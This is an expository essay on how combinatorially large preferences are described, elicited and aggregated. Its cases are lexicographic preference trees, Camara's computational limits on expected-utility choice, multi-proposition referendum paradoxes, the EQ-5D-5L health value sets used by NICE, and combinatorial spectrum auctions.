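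There are 10! × 2^10, or about 3.7 billion, lexicographic rankings of this simple kind, so an elicitor needs at least 32 yes-or-no answers to find the right one. Additive rankings include all of them, because weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 make each attribute outweigh all the later ones combined. With more equal weights, a good wine and a good dessert can together make up for a disappointing main course, which a fixed lexicographic order doesn't allow.

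Neither can express the diner's preference about wine. Lexicographic trees can, because they let the preferred values and the order of importance depend on the values of more important attributes. In the holiday example, the most important attribute is whether she leaves now or next month. If she leaves next month, transport comes next and then the city. If she leaves now, a single step of the tree ranks all six combinations of city and transport, so the ranking can reflect her trade-off between them. The elicitor can still compare two holidays quickly by following the tree down to the first step at which they differ. An additive formula can express the wine preference if it also adds points for pairs of values, such as red wine with meat, but ten attributes form 45 pairs.

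Some of these languages can also be learned efficiently from data. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) study a seller who knows what past customers bought but not what they rejected. They assume that better alternatives sell more often, and look for the tree that ranks past purchases highest on average. The number of purchases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. If the attributes have the same order of importance throughout the tree, a computer can find the best-fitting tree in polynomial time.

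The logarithm makes sense because they measure errors by how far alternatives are from their correct places in the ranking. A worse value on the kth most important yes-or-no attribute moves an alternative down by 1/2^k of the whole ranking. The top seven attributes therefore determine its place to within 1%, whether there are ten attributes or a thousand. For additive rankings, learning to predict pairwise comparisons takes a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. Predicting comparisons is a different standard from placing alternatives accurately, so the two results don't show that lexicographic rankings are easier to learn.

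Fargier and colleagues also say that lexicographic trees generally describe human behaviour accurately. This seems doubtful for something like a car, where most buyers would give up a little on their main concern for large gains elsewhere. Fargier and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the data too, because people may buy something else if their favourite is out of stock or an advertisement has swayed them.

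### Short descriptions and hard choices

The dinner involves no uncertainty. Choosing can be much harder when the options are lotteries, even if the agent's preferences can be stated in one line. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) gives an example. Someone may receive several kinds of fruit but can eat only one before the rest spoil, and she doesn't mind which. For each fruit, she chooses between a ticket that delivers it if a coin lands heads and one that delivers it if the same coin lands tails. She should choose heads for one fruit and tails for another, which guarantees that she gets something to eat. If she considers each fruit separately, the two tickets look equally good, so she may choose heads for all of them and get nothing half the time.

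The solution is obvious with a coin, but not with a many-sided die where each ticket pays on its own list of sides. Choosing one of two tickets for each of 50 fruits gives about 10^15 combinations. You can easily work out the value of any one combination by counting the sides on which at least one ticket pays, but no known method can quickly find the best combination in every case.

Camara proves this is hard using a logic problem called MAX 2-SAT, which is NP-hard. The task is to make as many conditions as possible true, where each has a form like "A is true or B is false". Each variable becomes a fruit, its two tickets stand for true and false, and each condition becomes a side of the die. A ticket pays on a side if its value makes that condition true, so the best set of tickets gives the best solution to the logic problem.

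His first theorem covers many more preferences than this one. It assumes that:

- The agent maximises expected utility, for some continuous utility function.
- She can choose from any menu of two lotteries, and from any "product menu", where she picks one option for each part of the decision independently.
- The time she needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. A product menu lists the options for each part, so n parts with k options each have a short description but k^n combinations.
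- The parts are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset her income comes from.
- P ≠ NP, which means that no method can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

Her utility must therefore be a sum with one term for each part. She then chooses as if she decided each part separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This restriction is severe, since an investor who cares only about her total income can satisfy all these conditions only if she is risk-neutral. Conversely, if her utility is such a sum and each term is easy to calculate, choosing from product menus is easy.

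She has more freedom when the parts aren't interchangeable. In another of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and how much to buy of many products, such as petrol and snow boots. How much she wants of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. She can make a shopping plan for each city, deciding on each product separately, and then choose the city with the best plan. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

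The general condition limits how many parts can depend on one another. Two parts are linked if her utility can't be split into one term that leaves out the first part and another that leaves out the second. The largest group of mutually linked parts that can be formed by deleting parts or merging linked ones may grow only as the logarithm of the number of parts. This result needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. A utility function that adds up scores for main course with wine, wine with last course, and so on along a line easily meets the condition. The fruit example fails it because every fruit is linked to every other, even though the utility function is very short. Camara stresses that being able to calculate the utility of an outcome is very different from being able to choose the best of many lotteries.

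One objection is that people don't need to choose well from every possible menu. Camara accepts that the theorem does not restrict what the agent chooses from any single menu, or from any finite list of menus, because she could memorise the answers. But someone has to find those answers first, and a memorised list doesn't cover new menus. Camara also grants that expected utility may be easy to maximise on the menus that matter in a particular problem, and recommends that economists check this. The objection seems good for an agent who faces the same few decisions repeatedly, but weak for an investor who sees new combinations every day.

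In a shorter paper, Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, replies to two more objections. People aren't computers, but the result needs only that they can't quickly solve problems that are thought to be fundamentally hard. It is also a worst-case result, so a method might find the best option in a minute for 99% of menus and settle for something worse in the rest. He answers that such a person isn't maximising expected utility, since the standard definition requires her to be right every time. This saves the theorem, but it also means that someone can consider the parts together and do very well on most menus. (The longer paper is still under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, according to Camara's website.)

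*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of the subjects in its experiment. This fits the theorem's prediction but does little to support its explanation, because laboratory tasks are usually small enough for a computer to check every combination.

Camara's last theorem is the most awkward for anyone who thinks an agent should have complete and consistent preferences. For many objectives, including the fruit example, a person who chooses quickly and always maximises the expected value of some utility function can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result, however small. (This relies on a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.) If she gives up consistency, she can guarantee at least half. With the fruit tickets, she can do this on average by tossing a separate coin for each fruit to decide which ticket to take. She then has at least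 an even chance of getting something to eat on any side of the die where some ticket could pay.

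## California's 1990 ballot and voting on many questions separately

A conditional preference network can record that someone wants white wine only with fish, but an ordinary referendum ballot can't record that kind of preference. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, on subjects including child care, transport and term limits, with 2^28 = 268,435,456 possible combined outcomes. Learning one voter's full ranking of these outcomes would take at least 7.1 billion yes-or-no answers, or more than 2,000 years at ten seconds each. The ballot instead had 28 yes-or-no questions, and each proposition passed if it got more yes votes than no votes.

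This works well if preferences are separable, because a voter's 28 answers then make up her favourite combination. Otherwise, her best answer to one question may depend on the result of another. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build prisons. A voter who thinks the prisons are overcrowded might most want both to pass, but prefer neither to only one. She does best to vote yes on each if the other will pass and no if it will fail, but she has to vote on both before she knows either result.

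Even if a voter's preferences are separable, her ballot doesn't show how she would trade one proposition against another. Brams and colleagues prove that counting each proposition separately is equivalent to scoring whole combinations. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every proposition on which they agree and subtracts one for every disagreement, and the combination with the most points wins. The count therefore treats a voter's 28 answers as a ranking of all 268 million combinations in 29 levels, as if every proposition mattered equally to her.

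### A winner with no votes

Suppose three people vote YYN, YNY and NYY on three proposals (Y for yes, N for no). Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the result is YYY, which nobody voted for. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) defines the paradox as a case where the winning combination gets the fewest votes or ties for the fewest. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, somebody must have voted for the winning combination, because any two majorities share at least one voter.

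Brams and colleagues looked for real cases in images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. Eleven of the 28 propositions won there (the statewide results differed on several), and no voter had chosen that combination of 11 yeses and 17 noes. The table shows this case and some of their others.

| Vote | Winning combination | Share who chose it | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 propositions, 1990 | 11 yes, 17 no | 0% | tied for last |
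| Three environmental propositions, 1990 | yes, no, yes | 5.9% | 5th of 8 |
| US House on the budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, 1993 | yes to both | 18% | 3rd of 4 |
| President, Senate and House, 1980 | Republican, Republican, Democrat | 14.3% | 4th of 8 |
| President, Senate and House, 1976 | all Democrat | 40.8% | 1st of 8 |

For the presidential elections, they had no individual ballots and treated each congressional district as one voter, which probably hides many mixed ballots.

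The first row is less surprising than it sounds. There were about 149 combinations for every voter, so more than 99% of combinations had to get no votes. The most common ballot left every proposition blank (1.75% of voters), followed by a no vote on all 28 (1.72%). Only 0.29% of voters followed all of the *Los Angeles Times*'s recommendations on the propositions.

Abstention explains part of the result, since anyone who left any proposition blank could not match the winning combination. Between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters skipped each proposition, with an average of 11.4%. If they had skipped propositions independently, only about 3% would have answered all 28. The true share must be higher, because blanks cluster on the same ballots. But a match would have been unlikely even without abstention. If all 1.8 million voters had answered every question, every result had been 60 to 40, and answers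 had been independent, we would expect about one matching ballot. Closer results would make a match even less likely.

Abstention matters even less for the three environmental propositions, on forests, water and parks. The county backed the first and third and narrowly rejected the second. Of 1,672,793 ballots, 99,176 had that combination, compared with 430,807 for three yeses and 422,916 for three noes. Among the 1,379,116 ballots with no blanks on the three propositions, the same combination still wins when each proposition is decided separately. It appears on 7.2% of those ballots and is still the fifth most common of the eight combinations.

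### What the ballots leave open

A combination that is no voter's favourite may still be every voter's second choice. Suppose Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe are the three voters with ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, and the proposals are a bus depot, a skate park and a night market. Each voter wants only the two projects planned for other streets. Xenia, whose street would get the market, values each of the other two projects at 1 and building nothing at 0. The table gives three versions of her preferences, and the other two voters' preferences follow the same pattern.

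| Xenia's view of the market | Value to her of all three projects | Place among the eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| It costs her 1 | 1 | tied for second |
| It costs her 3 | −1 | fifth |
| It costs her 1, but building all three would bankrupt the town | far below 0 | last |

The ballots are the same in all three versions. In the first, the result is good for everyone. In the second, all three voters would rather build nothing, although their preferences are separable. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, use the same three ballots to show that this can happen. They also prove that whenever nobody voted for the winning combination, there are separable preferences under which every voter prefers its exact opposite. This is possible because each voter disagrees with the winning combination on at least one proposal and may care about that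 proposal more than all the others together.

Every Los Angeles voter who answered all 28 questions might therefore have preferred the outcome with all 28 results reversed. That is hard to believe, but we can't rule it out from the ballots. It would be impossible if voters cared equally about every proposition, because they could not then all prefer another combination to the one the separate majorities chose.

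The third version requires non-separable preferences. If Xenia's preferences were separable, her worst outcome would be the market alone, the opposite of her ballot. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou 2000) shows that without separability, majority voting can select a combination that every voter ranks last, or a Condorcet loser, which would lose to every other combination head to head. The paper reports a real example of one such failure from a vote on the Internet.

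Non-separable preferences can do harm even when someone did vote for the winning combination. In an example from Chevaleyre and colleagues, five residents vote on a swimming pool and a tennis court:

- Two want only the pool, and two want only the court.
- All four would accept the other facility alone as second best, then neither, and they like having both least.
- The fifth wants both, then the pool alone, then the court alone.

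If all five voters vote for their favourites, each facility passes by three votes to two, and the town builds both. This is the worst outcome for four of them, and only the fifth voted to build both.

The four are voting optimistically, as if the other question will go the way they want. Chevaleyre and colleagues say that experiments suggest most voters do this. If the four voted pessimistically instead, each assuming that the other facility would pass, they would vote no twice and the town would build nothing, though all five voters would prefer either facility to nothing.

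The environmental propositions are harder to judge. Brams and colleagues call the winning combination a "dubious compromise" and point out that over four times as many ballots had three yeses. But the two combinations differ only on the water proposition, which more people opposed than supported. If preferences were separable, the winner would have beaten three yeses in a direct vote. Even then, it is unclear whether it would have beaten three noes. Of the complete ballots, 529,983 supported both forests and parks and 487,018 opposed both. The other 362,115 supported one and opposed the other, and their choice would depend on which mattered more to them.

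### How common non-separable preferences are

We can't tell from the Los Angeles ballots whether preferences were separable, because each voter reported only one combination. More than three-quarters of voters gave the same response (yes, no or blank) on the water and parks propositions, which Brams and colleagues take as evidence that people saw them as related. However, someone who likes every environmental measure, whatever else passes, would vote yes on both, and her preferences are separable. Brams and colleagues accept that the people who voted yes or no on all three propositions probably had mostly separable preferences. They are guessing when they say they expect much more dependence among the other 49%.

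There is good reason to expect some dependence between propositions that cost money. The three measures would have authorised bonds of $742 million, $340 million and $437 million. A voter willing to let the state borrow up to $1.2 billion could accept any two of them, but not all three. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats model voters who care about the cost of the combined outcome, and find that these voters' preferences are non-separable in all but the most extreme cases. This doesn't show that many real voters add up the costs.

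Surveys provide more direct evidence. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) models how people answer questions about single issues when their views on those issues depend on one another. A respondent who wants new prisons only if sentences get longer may support new prisons when asked about sentences first, and oppose them when asked about prisons first. If preferences are separable, the order should make no difference. In two survey experiments, *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) found that non-separable preferences explained the changes in answers due to question order, while respondents' political knowledge, party and ideology did not.

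This is good evidence that some people have such preferences and that they affect answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. But a minority of respondents could produce an order effect, so we can't infer from the effect alone how many voters are affected or how often a referendum result would change. The case against the 1990 ballot is therefore much weaker than the lack of supporters suggests, although voting separately on related bond measures could well do real harm.

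### Sequences, packages and conditional ballots

Several methods let voters express more than they can by answering 28 questions separately. The table shows what a voter would have to do under each method in an election with 28 propositions.

| Method | Work for each voter | Rounds of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 28 answers | 1 |
| Voting in sequence | 28 answers | 28 |
| Packages of two or three propositions | about 72 combinations to approve or rank | 1 |
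| Conditional ballot, each proposition depending on the one before | 55 answers | 1 |
| Conditional ballot, each depending on all earlier ones | 268,435,455 answers | 1 |

In a sequential vote, voters learn each result before they answer the next question. Lacy and Niou find that this prevents the election of a Condorcet loser or an outcome that everyone ranks last. When voters reach the last question, all the others are settled, so they are choosing between two complete combinations, and the winner has beaten at least one other combination.

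In the town with five voters, the pool passes if it comes first, and then four of the five vote against the court. If the court comes first and the voters again start by voting for their favourites, the court passes and the pool fails. So whoever sets the order can decide the result. According to Chevaleyre and colleagues, sequential voting is safe if the questions can be put in an order where nobody's answer depends on a later question. Neither order is safe for the pool and the court, but a dinner party could vote on the main course and then the wine, provided nobody's choice of main course depends on the wine.

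Voting in sequence also doesn't help Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe in the second version of their preferences. Their answers don't depend on earlier results, so all three projects still pass, even though everyone would rather have none. They could avoid this by trading votes and agreeing to reject everything. Lacy and Niou point out that trading votes and voting in sequence are both easier in a legislature than in a referendum.

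Brams and colleagues suggest dividing the 28 propositions into about ten packages of two or three related ones, and letting voters approve as many combinations in each package as they like, or rank them. Eight packages of three and two packages of two give 72 combinations in total. They think ranking more than eight combinations in a package would be too demanding. Someone has to choose the packages, and voters still can't express how their preference on one proposition depends on the outcome of another in a different package.

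For larger packages, a ballot must record more than the voter's favourite combination. If each ballot on the 28 propositions had counted as one vote for a complete combination, a no on all 28 would have won with the support of one voter in 58.

A conditional ballot is a CP-net that voters fill in at the polling station. They might answer the parks question twice, once assuming the water measure passes and once assuming it fails. Officials can settle the propositions in a fixed order, using the answer on each ballot that matches the results so far. This gives the same outcome as a sequential vote if voters would have given the same answers in that vote, so the order can still determine which propositions pass.

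Officials could instead use the ballots to compare whole combinations. This avoids that problem, but the computation can be very hard. Lukasiewicz and Malizia show that even deciding whether some combination loses to no other by a majority is, as far as anyone knows, harder than solving an NP-complete problem. Three related propositions, though, give only eight combinations to compare, and a conditional ballot needs at most seven answers from each voter.

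## Health states, where a formula ranks 3,125 alternatives from a small sample

Unlike Californians voting on 28 propositions, health agencies need to rank combinations, because they compare treatments for very different illnesses. The EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire from the EuroQol foundation, describes health by five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients rate each from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do it). The five ratings together describe a health state, from 11111 (full health) to 55555 (the worst), so there are 5^5 = 3,125 states.

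A value set gives each state a number, with 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative numbers for states worse than being dead. Multiplying the number by the years a patient spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so five years at 0.6 count as three QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, compares the extra cost of a treatment with the extra QALYs it provides. Patients in a trial may report any of the 3,125 states, so NICE needs a value for each one.

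The 3,125 states form 4,881,250 pairs. If we assume only that fewer problems are better, we can settle 756,250 pairs, or 15%, because one state is at least as good as the other on every attribute. The rest are trade-offs, such as more pain against less anxiety. To rank the states from scratch, one person would have to give at least 31,800 yes-or-no answers, which would take 88 hours at ten seconds each. In the studies behind value sets, each person instead values ten or twenty states, and more than 96% of the states are not valued by anyone.

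### Trading years for health

In the main question, called the time trade-off, the interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. If seven years in full health are as good as ten years in the state, the state's value is 0.7.

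This doesn't work for a state the respondent considers worse than being dead, since she would rather have no years at all than ten years in it. The interviewer then adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the state. If she finds these twenty years as good as six years in full health, she would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten in the state, and the state's value is −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, when she would give up all ten healthy years.

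EuroQol's standard design has 86 states in ten blocks of ten, and each respondent values one block. According to *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines*, each block contains the worst state (55555), one very mild state and eight in between. With the usual 1,000 respondents, everyone values 55555, about 200 people value each of the five mild states, and about 100 value each of the other 80. *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the 'Lite' Protocol* describes an alternative that collects the same number of answers, 10,000, from 500 people by asking each about twenty states.

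The standard interview also has seven paired choices, in which the respondent says which of two health states is better. There are 28 sets of seven, so the whole study covers at most 196 of the 4.9 million pairs. Analysts can estimate how far apart two states are from how respondents split, since 90–10 suggests a bigger difference than 55–45. Reward models are fitted to comparisons of text in much the same way. But as Devlin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, paired choices give only relative values, whereas the time trade-off is anchored at 1 for full health and 0 for death.

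Devlin and colleagues combined both kinds of answer from 996 people to produce a value set for England. Independent reviewers criticised the data and how the model combined them, and NICE declined to use the value set. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues therefore planned a new study without paired choices, described in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (2023). They kept the 86 standard states and added 16 to improve the model's predictions, making 102.

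For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 people in 2023, nearly all by video. Each person valued ten states, which gave 12,000 answers, or about 118 for each state valued. The model allows for some respondents giving generally higher values than others. It also treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because a respondent who gave it had no more years to trade.

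### Twenty numbers

The formula that fills in the other states is additive, like the points on the café's breakfast form. As ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains, each level of each attribute below full health has its own deduction. Five attributes with four such levels each need 20 deductions. These are the ones for England from 2018:

| | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme or unable |
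|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

Take someone in state 21342, who has slight problems walking, no problems with self-care, moderate problems with usual activities, severe pain and slight anxiety. The value is

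1 − 0.058 − 0 − 0.063 − 0.276 − 0.078 = 0.525,

so ten years in this state count as 5.25 QALYs. If a drug reduced the pain from severe to moderate, the value would rise by 0.192. The worst state comes to −0.285, compared with −0.567 in the new UK value set.

The table ranks every pair of states, including pairs that nobody has compared. Moderate problems with walking and no other problems (0.924) rank just above slight anxiety and no other problems (0.922). Slight problems with self-care tie with slight problems with usual activities. Many of the 3,125 states must tie, because three decimal places allow only 1,286 values between −0.285 and 1.

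### What adding up assumes

An additive formula requires more than separable preferences, such as preferring less pain whatever else is wrong. It also requires a given change in pain to matter equally in every state. In the English figures, severe pain lowers a state's value by 0.276 whether the patient is otherwise healthy or can't walk, wash or work.

Suppose severe pain really lowers the otherwise healthy patient's quality of life by 0.276 but the disabled patient's by only 0.176, because she already has so many other problems. For every year that a drug relieves her pain, the formula overstates the drug's benefit by 0.1 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, NICE would overvalue the drug by £2,500 a year for her. If problems make each other worse, the formula understates the benefit instead.

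Analysts can allow for this with interaction terms, which change the deduction for particular combinations. There are ten pairs of attributes, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of problems, so the formula would need 160 more numbers. The average values of 102 states can't determine 180 numbers, however many people value each state. Allowing for every interaction, not just those between pairs, would take 3,124 numbers, so every state except full health would have to be valued separately.

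Rowen and colleagues say in their protocol that they know of no evidence for such interactions in existing data, and that estimating all of them would take an unmanageable number of states. I give the lack of evidence limited weight, since most of the data come from the same 86 states, which EuroQol chose for fitting an additive model. Studies of this kind can test a few interactions at a time but could easily miss others.

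The UK's previous value set did include one. It used an older version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, which has three levels for each attribute and 243 states. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, describe a single extra deduction of 0.269 for any state with at least one extreme problem, however many there are. This affects 211 of the 243 states and is larger than the deduction for extreme problems with self-care. It can also reverse the order of two states:

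| | No anxiety | Extreme anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme problems with mobility only | 0.336 | 0.100 |
| Some problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities and pain | 0.587 | 0.082 |

Without anxiety, four lesser problems are better than one extreme mobility problem, partly because they avoid the extra deduction for having an extreme problem. With extreme anxiety, that deduction applies either way, and the single mobility problem is slightly better. No additive formula can produce this reversal, because anxiety would lower both values by the same amount.

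One test is to fit the formula to some of the states and see how well it predicts people's average values for the rest. This requires many answers for each state. If individual answers for a state have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.04, so a prediction that misses that average by 0.04 may still be good. The 16 extra states in the UK study came from an earlier, larger design, in which they gave the best predictions. But Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, cite recent critics who ask whether anyone has properly validated the extrapolation from the sampled states to all 3,125.

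Cheng and colleagues provide an indirect check by applying the England and UK value sets to the same 7,169 people from a national health survey. The averages are almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.891, but each person's two scores differ by 0.020 on average. Among the 159 people who rated their own health as very bad, the averages are 0.313 and 0.243. If both formulas estimate the same public's values, at least one of them gives an average for this group that is wrong by 0.035 or more. But the public's values may not be the same in both, since the England study interviewed different people several years earlier. We can't tell which formula is closer because there is no true value to compare either with.

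### States that hardly anyone is in

One criticism of the English study was that its 86 states didn't represent those that usually arise in assessments of treatments. This is close to the argument that preferences only have to settle the choices people face, which is tempting because severe states were rare in the survey. Of the 7,169 people, 45% were in full health and 90% had no severe or extreme problem. Only 24 had severe or extreme problems on all five attributes, yet everyone in a standard valuation study must value 55555, the worst state.

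Rowen and colleagues reply that choosing states by how common they are doesn't improve predictions even for the common ones, and that it biases the value sets. The analyst needs a set of states from which to estimate each deduction. If most people with severe pain also have severe mobility problems, for example, a sample of common states makes it hard to tell how much each problem lowers the value. The sample therefore needs some states with only one of the two, even if few patients are in them. Such states serve the same purpose as Savage's unavailable acts, which separated the cook's beliefs from her desires.

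So asking only about common health states would be a mistake. The full ranking still takes only 20 numbers, however many unusual states the questionnaire includes.

### What the new numbers did to decisions

Until 2026, NICE had analysts convert answers on the five-level questionnaire to the old three-level value set, which dates from interviews in 1993. Biz and colleagues matched each of the 243 states on the old questionnaire with its counterpart on the new one, and found many pairs of states that the old and new value sets rank in opposite order. A treatment that moved a patient between two such states would count as an improvement under one value set and a harm under the other.

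NICE adopted the new value set for adult evaluations on 27 August 2026, with transitional arrangements. Its April consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), argued that the old values no longer reflected public preferences and that methods had improved. It proposed applying the new set only to evaluations starting after the change, without reopening existing recommendations.

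To estimate the effect, Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions. The percentages are averages for each group:

| Treatments | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | up 12.5% | down 11.1% |
| Other illnesses, longer life | 11 | up in 7, down in 4 | down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other illnesses, better quality of life only | 11 | down 37.5% | up 61.4% |

The worst state has nearly the same value in both sets (−0.594 and −0.567), but the average across all states rises from 0.137 to 0.322. Suppose the value of a patient's state rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and that of a milder state from 0.8 to 0.85. A drug that gives her an extra year in her present state then gains 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a drug that moves her to the milder state for a year gains 0.2 instead of 0.3. The new values therefore favour longer life over relief more than the old ones did.

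These effects are large enough to change decisions. If a treatment that only improves quality of life cost £20,000 per QALY under the old values, the average increase would raise that cost to about £32,000. NICE (2025) announced in December that its threshold would change to a range of £25,000 to £35,000, so the treatment would move from below the range to near the top of it. The averages don't show how many of the 39 decisions would have been different, because that depends on how close each was to the threshold.

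The treatments that lost out include those for migraine, psoriasis, alopecia and sleep apnoea. NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off, and says it will promote the flexibility its methods already allow. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association did its own check of 71 appraisals. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that these appraisals showed the same pattern and that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association's members sell those medicines, but its finding agrees with NICE's own assessment.

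These changes show how much can depend on the few numbers used to calculate values for all the states nobody was asked about. They don't measure the effect of leaving out interactions, because the two value sets also differ in their questionnaires, respondents, interview methods and dates.

### Whether there is a ranking to find

All of this assumes that respondents already have values for health states and that a good interview can find them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one. In their experiments from the early 1970s, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing and pricing produced opposite rankings, so the answers can't both have come from a single stored ranking.

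Choosing between two health states resembles choosing between bets, while the time trade-off resembles pricing a bet, but in years of life instead of money, so we might expect the two methods to give different results. The England value set used both methods and the UK one used only the time trade-off, and their scores differ most for the worst health. Among people with at least one severe or extreme problem, the UK scores are 0.060 lower on average, and pain accounts for 0.054 of the difference. This fits the idea that the method helps to create the answer, but the evidence is weak because the two studies also differed in their respondents, interviewers and models.

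The interviews give better evidence. In the English study, answers varied with the interviewer and clustered at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, the easiest values to reach in the questioning. So many people are unlikely to have had a stored value of exactly 0.5 for a state they had just read about. The newer protocol has tighter checks, and the UK study planned to retrain interviewers and drop their data if 40% or more of their interviews broke the rules. Better training should make the answers more consistent, but that wouldn't show that respondents had them before the interview.

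Respondents also disagree with their own answers. After the time trade-off questions, the interviewer shows them the ranking their answers imply and asks which states they would reconsider. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* explains that they can mark a state but can't give it a new value. The UK study excluded the marked answers. This removes some mistakes, but someone who was forming her preferences during the interview might have given a different answer after seeing the whole ranking, and the study didn't collect that answer.

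Averaging over 1,200 people cancels most of the randomness in individual answers, but it doesn't remove any bias that the question introduces in the same direction for everyone. For mild states, the method may not matter much. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, applied both value sets to 7,776 people and got averages of 0.827 and 0.819. The doubts are more serious for severe states, which few respondents have experienced.

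One reply is that NICE needs one rule for all treatments, and it can defend a public value set that comes from a representative sample, a consistent method and open checks, even if the set doesn't match any one person's preferences. The UK study had a steering group, an independent quality control team that checked the data at several stages, and sessions with patients and members of the public. Nobody in the sample ranked all 3,125 states, but the final ranking can still be a fairer basis for decisions than leaving each committee to judge how bad migraine is compared with psoriasis.

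I find this reply convincing as a case for having a value set, but it doesn't settle which one NICE should choose, because several methods could be defensible and still give different answers. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that the interviewers ask people about their own health, whereas researchers in other studies ask how the health service should set priorities. When asked about care at the end of life, many people would choose better quality of life over longer life, but the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. The answers don't contradict each other, because the questions differ, but someone has to decide which question should count.

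NICE describes the new set as a more accurate picture of what matters to people, which is a stronger claim than that the set is defensible. NICE (2025) decided in advance that the assessment of the set's effects on past decisions would not influence whether it adopted the set. That makes sense if the values are measurements, because unwelcome results are no reason to reject a measurement. But if the values are partly a product of the method, choosing a method is partly a policy decision, and the effect on people with migraine is relevant to that decision.

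## Spectrum auctions, where finding the best allocation can itself need exponential communication

NICE can value 3,125 health states with 20 numbers because it assumes that the effects of different problems add up. Companies buying radio licences often can't assume that the values of different licences add up. In 2014 Canada offered 98 mobile broadband licences at auction, covering seven blocks of spectrum in each of 14 areas, according to the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. These licences can be combined into 2^98 bundles, or about 3 × 10^29.

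The real number of choices was smaller, partly because the government treated some blocks as identical, which cut the number of bundles to about 1.8 × 10^24. No bidder could win more than two of the five paired blocks (those with separate frequencies for sending and receiving) in any area. That left 27 options per area and 27^14 overall, or about 1.09 × 10^20, which matches the estimate of 109 quintillion in PolicyTracker's *Canadian 700 MHz auction*. A tighter limit on the large national carriers left them 18 options per area, or 3.7 × 10^17 bundles, which would take about 12 billion years to read out at one per second.

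### Two licences, three numbers

Suppose two licences are for sale, East and West. A train operator needs a signal along a line that crosses both areas, while a start-up has the money to build only one network. Their values, in millions of dollars, are:

| | East alone | West alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train operator | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Start-up | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The licences are complements for the train operator, because they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes for the start-up, because they are worth less together than that sum. The auctioneer can't work out the value of the pair from the separate values in either case, so she needs three numbers from each bidder. With m licences, she needs 2^m − 1 numbers from each.

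A ranking would not be enough, because the auctioneer has to compare one bidder's gain with another's. An allocation is efficient if it maximises the total value to the bidders. Here, that means giving the train operator both licences, for a total of 30. If the seller auctioned the licences one after the other, the train operator might pay 12 for East and then lose West. Combinatorial auctions avoid this risk by letting bidders bid on bundles.

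### What two bidders must tell the auctioneer

The auctioneer wants only one good allocation. With two bidders and 20 licences, she can write it down in 20 bits, one for each licence. An auction therefore looks like a good case for the reply that only decision-relevant comparisons matter, since she could ask only about bundles that might be part of the best allocation.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that this doesn't work in general. They assume only that an extra licence never makes a bundle less valuable. In the worst case, two bidders competing for m licences must send at least C(m, m/2) bits to identify the efficient allocation, where C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the licences. For 20 licences, that is 184,756 bits.

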